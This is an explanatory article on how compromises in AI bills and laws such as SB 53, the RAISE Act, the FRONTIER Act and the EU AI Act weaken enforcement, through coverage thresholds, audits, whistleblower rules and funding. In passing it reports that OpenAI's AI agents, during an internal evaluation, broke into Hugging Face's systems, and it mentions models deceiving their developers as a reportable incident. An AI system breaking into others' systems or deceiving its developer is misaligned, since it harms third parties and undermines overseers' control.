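# Compromises in AI legislation and their effect on enforcement

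## How an AI law is enforced and where bargaining changes it

AI legislation governs how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since 2024 much of it has dealt with frontier models, the general-purpose systems whose training takes the most computation. Most US bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to the developers of these models. The US Congress has so far passed no such law, though several bills and drafts were circulating in the first week of December 2026.

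AI bills change a great deal between the first draft and the vote. A sponsor who is short of votes may raise the size at which a company comes under the law, drop an inspection requirement or delay the starting date. A change that a sponsor makes to win votes or reduce opposition is called a concession. The harm to enforcement is hard to see on the day of the vote, because officials may not need the missing power until years later. Judging a concession therefore requires some knowledge of how officials enforce an AI law.

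### Disclosure, licensing and prohibition

AI laws differ most in what a company has to do before it may release a model. Under a disclosure law, the company doesn't need permission, but it must publish how it manages risks and report certain events. If it fails to, the state steps in afterwards. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is an example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, places SB 53 among the lighter approaches because it has developers disclose their basic precautions against catastrophic harm.

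Under a licensing law, a company may not release a model until an authority approves it. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California announced on 3 December 2026, would work this way. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime for advanced models. The difference from a disclosure law matters most when the authority is slow or short of staff, because models then wait for approval instead of being released with nobody checking the paperwork. A cut to the agency's budget would therefore help developers under a disclosure law like SB 53 but hurt them under MONITOR.

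A company cannot apply for permission to build what a law prohibits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would also halt the training of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly violate some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The Senate and House versions both went to committee, and neither has become law.

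Actual laws mix these types. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements that other systems must meet before sale, and requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation. Bargaining can also move a proposal from one type towards another. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it a year later with SB 53, which has no such requirement. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that passed mostly match what companies were already doing.

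### The bills and laws

| Text | What it is | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House draft with duties for the largest developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models | Discussion draft of June 2026; its sponsors have since split it up |
| FRONTIER Act | The frontier-safety part of that draft, reworked | In a House committee since July 2026 |
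| Revised FRONTIER Act | A new version from one of the two lead sponsors, which would leave stricter state laws standing | Summary published in November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Senate licensing bill | Announced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | House draft with binding federal standards and government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | An AI company's own proposal for a federal law | Private text, leaked in October 2026 |
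| California SB 53 | Disclosure law for frontier developers | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure law for frontier developers | Law since December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure law that also requires outside audits | Law; the legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| Colorado SB 189 | Law on automated decisions about people, in fields such as hiring and lending | Law |
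| EU AI Act | General AI law of the European Union | Law since 2024; its duties start in stages |

The first three rows are related. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which FedScoop defines as a bill not yet formally introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split it into smaller bills because the full bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

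Trahan reworked that bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Her 19 November release, carried by Targeted News Service, gave a section-by-section summary and promised the full text later. "The FRONTIER Act" can therefore refer to two quite different versions, and the July version is the one with bipartisan sponsors.

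Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three newest proposals with formal support from both parties. The representatives released an outline first, and Beyer said in the announcement that they were still seeking advice on the wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

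Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers. Politico published the text on 16 October. A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the draft represents proposals the company had already made in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and every provision would be open to bargaining again.

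### From a breach to a sanction

Suppose a developer has published a safety plan that promises to test, before every release, whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. With a rival about to launch, the developer skips the test and releases its model a month early. The state can penalize the developer only if five conditions hold.

An AI law can be enforced only against the companies it covers. Legislators usually define coverage by training computation, revenue or spending, so a developer just below the threshold has no obligations under the law, however dangerous its model is.

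A duty has to bind the company on the day it skips a test, and a few words can decide whether one does. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety plan. Without "implement, comply with", the developer in the example would have broken no rule, since it did write and publish a plan. The duty would also start only a year after enactment, so a test skipped in month eleven would go unpunished.

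To enforce the law, the authority must be able to learn of a breach. An outsider cannot detect a skipped test, so an inspector or auditor with access must find it, or an employee must report it.

The authority needs legal power, staff and money to act. The sanction also has to matter to the company, either by costing it more than it earned by launching early or by taking the model off the market.

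All five must hold at once, so a concession that removes one can make the rest of a bill useless. New York's RAISE Act comes fairly close to this. The first version required outside evaluation of models. That requirement met fierce opposition, and according to CSIS, the signed text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS also lists RAISE as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protections. That leaves chiefly the developer's duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a developer skipped a test and no incident followed, it would not have to file a report, and New York would probably not find out.

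The change from the Great American AI Act, drafted in June, to the FRONTIER Act in July provides two more examples. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft protected employees across the industry who report wrongdoing. The July bill sets up a confidential channel for reports but has no such protection, so an employee could tell the government about the skipped test and then lose their job for it. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let the responsible office pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill contains neither provision, though it gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Some of the missing parts may have gone into companion bills when the sponsors split the draft,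 but those bills could fail even if FRONTIER passes.

### The deterrence formula

Most companies will never face a sanction, and a law does most of its work on those that comply because they expect one. The economist Gary Becker gave this expectation its standard form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He treated breaking a rule as a choice under risk. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a breach pays when

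G > p × F

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty. The steps of enforcement sit inside p. For a company that the law covers and a duty that binds, p is the chance that the authority learns of the breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts and wins. Without coverage or a binding duty, p is zero.

In an invented example, a company would gain $50 million by skipping the test and launching early. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the June draft's top penalty as $1 million a day, so a single violation lasting 200 days would cost the company $200 million. Regular audits give the authority a 50 per cent chance of learning about the skipped test, and when it does, it succeeds in imposing the penalty 80 per cent of the time. The probability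 of a penalty, p, is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expected penalty is $80 million, which is more than the company would gain by skipping the test.

If the sponsor then gives up the audits to win a committee vote, the chance of learning about a violation falls to one in eight. That lowers p to 0.1 and the expected penalty to $20 million. Skipping the test now pays by $30 million on average, though the fine in the bill hasn't changed. To restore deterrence through the fine alone, the legislature would have to set it above $500 million.

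Two milder concessions together do equal damage, though neither would look fatal if examined alone. If weaker audits halve the chance of learning to 25 per cent, and a smaller budget halves the chance of success to 40 per cent, p is again 0.1.

Becker noted that raising a fine costs the state little, while raising the chance of detection takes more work by inspectors and courts. A legislature can make up for fewer audits with higher fines only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has and legislatures usually cap fines. Becker also showed that people who like risk respond more to a given percentage rise in the chance of punishment than to the same percentage rise in its severity. If the leaders of AI companies like risk, which seems plausible of some founders, detection matters more than a simple calculation of the expected fine implies.

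The gain G also changes. A duty that writes existing industry practice into law costs companies almost nothing, and while that remains true, nearly any penalty will get them to comply. But when a competitor is about to launch, the practice becomes expensive and the same penalty may no longer be enough. Schiff makes a related point about voluntary promises in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, saying that companies that put safety first risk falling behind the others.

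The formula leaves out several things. One is reputation, since customers and investors may punish a company more harshly than a court would. But they also have to find out about the violation, so reputation mostly adds to F and does little to raise p. An order to stop, unlike a fine, removes the gain itself, so a one-month suspension would wipe out the $50 million in the example even with no penalty. Governments can sometimes do this already. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

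Fines also come after the harm. The federal texts concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and a fine cannot undo the deaths. A company that caused much greater harm might go bankrupt before paying anything. This is the main argument for licences and stop orders, which can work before the harm happens.

Finally, Becker's model assumes that the offender chooses to offend, but some AI incidents involve no such choice by a person. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the incident helped prompt several of the pending bills. The break-in could have happened without anyone weighing it against a fine. A penalty can still help in such a case, but only indirectly, by giving the developer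 a reason to spend more on containment beforehand.

### Why legislators concede

The plainest reason for compromise is that Democrats would normally need Republican votes to pass a bill. They won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues put the new margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. If President Donald Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

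A veto is a realistic possibility. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The administration's actions are harder to interpret than its statements, though. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

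Industry opposition shapes the text earlier, often before a bill is introduced. Companies have information that legislators lack, and some propose their own wording. Assessments of Anthropic's draft, for example, differ. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

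Legislators are also unsure what will work. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 began without an audit rule, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. A legislator who doubts that good auditors exist yet can vote in good faith to drop such a rule.

A concession to one side may lose votes on the other. The June draft's freeze on state laws is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, criticized the preemption clause, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

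Sponsors sometimes give up provisions that a bill is better without. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that the June draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but was harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. The sponsors then took comments for seven weeks. They narrowed the preemption and sharpened the rules on audits and reports, according to the FRONTIER Act announcement carried by Capitol Releases. Bullock called the result by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though still flawed.

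Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was less enthusiastic. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he called the bill "not perfect" but defended it as one that could pass. Both men have a point, because the bill gained better audits but lost its whistleblower protections and the money for the office over the same seven weeks. If the July text became law without companion bills, the Under Secretary would receive better reports but have no dedicated funds for staff to read them.

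## Coverage thresholds and definitions

A legislator can exempt a company from an AI law by raising one threshold in the definitions. The bill keeps all its safety provisions, but they apply only to companies still above the threshold.

California's SB 53 went through this kind of bargaining in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September text, *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who counts as a covered developer. The last change may matter more than the other two.

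### What a threshold can measure

Most frontier bills start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model a rough estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) at work on each piece of text, and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the usual American one. DeepSeek then built R1 on top of V3, and R1 came close enough to the best American models in January 2025 to shake stock markets. Neither number would have caught it.

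Compute still has advantages as a threshold. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concluded that compute is the best first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a poor basis for deciding what precautions each one needs. Hooker (2024) was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a crude filter can work if someone reviews the models it selects. Most of the bills do not provide for that review.

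Revenue is easier to check than compute, but it tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance better than the danger of its models. Development spending more closely reflects what a laboratory is building, but the company decides which costs to call AI development. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives removes some of this discretion by counting money whether the company expensed, capitalised, deducted or amortised it. The same definition counts spending on security and evaluation, which gives a developer just under the threshold a small incentive to spend less on safety work.

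A capability test would directly measure the abilities that legislators fear, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and a poor test may miss some of them. A test based on use suits a tool for sorting job applications but not a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list its uses in advance.

The FRONTIER Act also requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of tasks. This definition excludes specialised systems for designing proteins or viruses regardless of how much compute they use, and such systems use far less than 10²⁶ operations anyway. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent threshold.

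| Text | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $50 million for any duty; over $500 million for a large developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July), base tier | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
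| FRONTIER Act (July), very large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties; revenue over $500 million in the last calendar year for a large developer |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing for training | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |

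The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois use roughly California's definitions. A bill for a testing programme at the Department of Energy also uses the 10²⁶ figure, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as a high threshold meant to exclude routine commercial AI.

The company tests differ more than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A developer with $600 million in revenue every year that has spent $900 million on AI over three years counts as a large developer in California. It would not count as one under the FRONTIER Act, because it falls short on spending. The July version would also displace California's rules on safety plans, so the developer would no longer have to publish a plan under state or federal law. Such a company is plausible, since a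 training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and $2 an hour, rough figures for an Nvidia H100 chip in 2025.

The federal bill would cover a fast-growing company sooner than California's law does, because its revenue and spending tests apply on the first day of every month. California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 counts as large only from January 2028.

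### Laboratories with money and no sales

Revenue tests work worst for laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale, and its stated plan was to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Under the June draft, a company like this could have trained a model of any size without taking on any obligations, because even the lowest tier required more than $50 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no such minimum.

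The July bill closed part of the gap because its base tier has no revenue test. Any developer past 10²⁶ operations must produce transparency reports and incident reports. The upper tiers apply only to developers that meet both a spending test and a revenue test. A laboratory that has spent $10 billion and earned nothing meets the spending test for both upper tiers but the revenue test for neither, so it would have no duty to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or register.

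The base tier may also require little of such a company. California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model, so a laboratory that releases nothing would only have to report incidents. Yet a company's most capable models can be ones it uses only internally.

Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test from the large-developer tier. Changing "and" to "or" would also work, but it would cover every company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue, including some that have spent fairly little.

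Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act sets its threshold by valuation, which would cover a laboratory with rich backers and no customers. Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would issue charters to smaller ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the framework does not define "AI company". A bank or supermarket chain that builds its own software might count.

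Company tests also depend on which companies are counted together. Both laws include affiliates' revenue so that a developer cannot escape coverage by moving its model into a subsidiary. SB 53's definition, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The July federal text covers only an entity that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but a company facing a large fine could argue for it, which better drafting would have prevented.

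### Who may move a threshold, and in which direction

More developers cross a fixed compute threshold each year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In October 2025, analysts thought only a few models had passed 10²⁶, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this scope creep, and it is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers also keep learning to get the same performance from less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

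Section 3(f) of the July FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official, the new Under Secretary of Commerce, respond only to the first trend. The Under Secretary may "increase" the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, and a review every two years must determine whether an increase is warranted. Yet the same subsection directs the official to set each threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If a review found that dangerous models now needed only 10²⁵ operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold.

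The size of the problem depends on how fast efficiency improves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, then after t months a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

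10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

If h is eight months, the requirement would halve three times by the first two-year review, to about 1.25 × 10²⁵. At the slow end of the range it would be about 3 × 10²⁵, and at the fast end less than 4 × 10²⁴. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that much of the gain appears only in large models. But even at the slow rate, a model with the abilities that justified the threshold would need far less compute than the threshold by the first review.

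Compute spent after the original training run sometimes makes this worse. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but not the computation a finished model uses to work on a problem. Models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer or in large teams. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that shifting spending towards this kind of use would weaken rules based on training compute. There was already a sign of this that year, when the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

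Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability without needing as much compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Adding up compute can also bring harmless companies under the law. Because the FRONTIER Act includes the original training run in the total, a startup that slightly adjusts somebody else's frontier model might count as having trained one.

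Allowing regulators to raise a coverage threshold but never lower it is a respectable position. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argued that the developers with the most compute will usually reach a dangerous capability first. If regulators watch those developers closely, the government learns of the danger before smaller developers can reproduce it and has time to prepare. A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps regulators focused on the developers most likely to reach new dangerous capabilities first. Investors also get some certainty, since no future regulator could extend the law to hundreds of startups with a new rule.

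This argument works for discovering new dangers but is weaker for known ones. If a 2027 model can help a novice make a pathogen, a cheaper 2029 model with the same ability is just as dangerous and more widely available, yet the law would no longer cover it. The clause would also let the Under Secretary raise a figure but not lower it again, and the bill sets no maximum. Outsiders could comment on the proposed rule and challenge it in court, but after that only Congress could reverse an increase that went too far. Letting the Under Secretary lower the compute figure to no less than 10²⁵, with a year's notice, would avoid this problem and address most of the worry about startups.

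The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by the cost of training at US cloud prices. As those prices fall, the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold rises without any official having to approve the change. The $140 million training run above would cost less than $100 million once prices had fallen by 30 per cent, though the model would be just as capable.

California's legislature kept the power to change the law's definitions. With the Attorney General's authority removed, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027. The statute calls for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Because this standard is relative, a definition drafted to it would exclude a model that was dangerous in 2027 but no longer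 leads in 2029. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

The EU gave its officials more discretion. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses none. The power to designate individual models would have helped with DeepSeek's R1, because any plausible compute threshold low enough to cover R1 would also have covered many ordinary models.

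### Companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating developers rather than individual models if their spending on AI research passes a level such as $1 billion a year. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company guards its models, what it does with them internally, and whether it acts on warnings. Rules for individual models miss much of this and have to be revised whenever training methods change. A company covered because of its spending stays covered whether its next model takes 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train.

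The proposal would cover a laboratory with no sales, and it would also have covered OpenAI's unreleased models in July 2026. It would miss dangerous models that cost little to build, such as one distilled from a frontier system for a few million dollars or a specialised biology model, because their developers would spend far too little to qualify. The FRONTIER Act uses part of this idea for its upper tiers but keeps the compute test as an entry condition, so a company that spent $20 billion without ever passing 10²⁶ operations in one model would have no obligations under it. Covering any developer that met either a spending test, meant for large companies, or a designation test, meant for unusual models, would address more of the danger than either test alone.

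### Definitions that act as thresholds

A company can also fall outside a law because of one word in it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The bill is a good example because it can be tested against a real event. Two days before it was introduced, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

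Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The break-in began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation. Government lawyers could perhaps argue that an attack on another company's live servers is no longer a structured test. But the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model, so that argument would not be enough.

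The revenue condition could exclude still more, because the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. If "system" means the individual model, every new model would be exempt when the least is known about it, because it would have no prior-year revenue. If the term means a whole product line, the line's earlier sales would count, so a model's newness would hardly matter.

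The testing exception has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if it counted as an incident every time they succeeded. The drafters could have kept that protection by exempting only misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that anything reaching a third party's computer would still count.

California's law was already in force at the time of the break-in, but its definition is also narrow, making loss of control of a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this among the concessions, describing it as limiting some incident categories to those that result in harm. A break-in that injures nobody would be reportable only if it qualified in another way, for instance as deception of the developer that shows a materially higher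 catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as an incident even if it causes no harm. For the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026, the injury requirement therefore matters more than the difference between $50 million and $500 million.

Proposed bans depend on definitions even more, because they contain little else. According to WLRN, a summary of the Sanders–Casar bill describes artificial superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government. "Match" is a far lower bar than "exceed". Current models already outdo most people at many intellectual tasks and do badly at others, so whether they match human performance depends on which tasks and which people are used for the comparison. The second part of the definition has the opposite problem, because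 it would be hard to prove that a system could overthrow the government before it had done so.

This uncertainty would make the ban hard to enforce. Developers often cannot predict before training which abilities a model will have, and US courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to know what they forbid. Some violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years, so defendants would certainly argue that the ban is too vague. The bill's temporary halt on training above 10²⁵ operations is much cruder but much easier to enforce. A workable ban would probably have to name test results or development methods as proxies for superintelligence, even though these would sometimes be wrong.

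In the EU AI Act the company itself may decide whether part of the law covers it. The Act treats AI as high-risk in listed fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The Commission's first draft of 2021 made nearly every system in those fields high-risk automatically. During the negotiations lawmakers added an exception, now Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or rights. It applies when a system does one of four things:

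- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted from the high-risk category, so most tools for ranking job applicants remain covered. For other systems in the category, the provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system and give the documentation to authorities on request.

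In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a stricter procedure, under which a provider claiming the exception would have had to notify the national authority, which would then have had three months to object. Under the final text, the authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but it must first suspect a misclassification, and the register is its best source of leads. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems. Authorities would then depend mostly on complaints, and the people affected often do not know that an AI system played a part in the decision about them.

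### How companies behave near a threshold

A threshold also changes what companies do, and the clearest evidence comes from French labour law. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits and follow a costlier procedure for mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In their main scenario, the economy lost 3.4 per cent of GDP because productive firms stayed small and wages did not adjust.

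Some of the clustering of firms just below size thresholds may come from misreporting rather than from firms staying small. *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that many firms near the threshold reported fewer employees than they had. Misreporting is in one respect easier for a regulator to deal with, because an inspector can count staff.

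An AI developer could respond in either way, by stopping a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations or by running past 10²⁶ and leaving some of the compute out of its total. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff. Leading companies have little incentive to avoid the threshold, because publishing a safety plan is a small burden compared with falling behind a rival. The incentive is stronger for a second-tier developer that could do nearly as well with slightly less compute, and it would grow if the duties became heavier. A licensing requirement at 10²⁶ would probably lead to far more models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations than a disclosure requirement does.

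Using several tiers makes crossing a threshold less abrupt, because each step adds fewer duties. In 2019 France took another approach, delaying most threshold-based duties until a firm had stayed above the threshold for five consecutive years. That delay suits a business like a bakery chain, but a frontier AI developer can go from founding to dangerous models in less than five years.

Raising a coverage threshold can leave a fast-growing company under lighter supervision, as happened in banking. After the financial crisis, Congress applied stricter federal supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, with votes from both parties, it raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, arguing that banks like his did not endanger the financial system. The bank's assets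 roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to over $200 billion, and it failed in March 2023. Regulators then invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect its depositors.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made the failure more likely. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and by the end of 2022, three months before the collapse, it would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement. That shortfall would have been a warning, but supervisors had others, and 31 of their findings against the bank were still open when it failed.

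The 2018 law also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but the Fed made little use of this power. A power to regulate companies below a threshold is only useful if officials are willing to use it, and the FRONTIER Act would not give the Under Secretary one.

### The case for high thresholds

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a safety plan and an annual audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.04 per cent for one earning $5 billion. A low threshold can therefore protect large companies from competition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the burden on startups when it first added a revenue test to SB 53. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill in a statement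 carried by Capitol Releases for focusing on the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

A regulator's time is also limited. An office with twenty specialists can get to know five developers well or collect paperwork from a hundred. The first is more realistic because the July bill provides no dedicated money for the office. In the deterrence formula, wider coverage raises p above zero for more companies, but it may lower p for the ones that matter most.

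High thresholds have also helped to win votes, but they do not always prevent a veto. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute test and added a revenue test for most of the duties.

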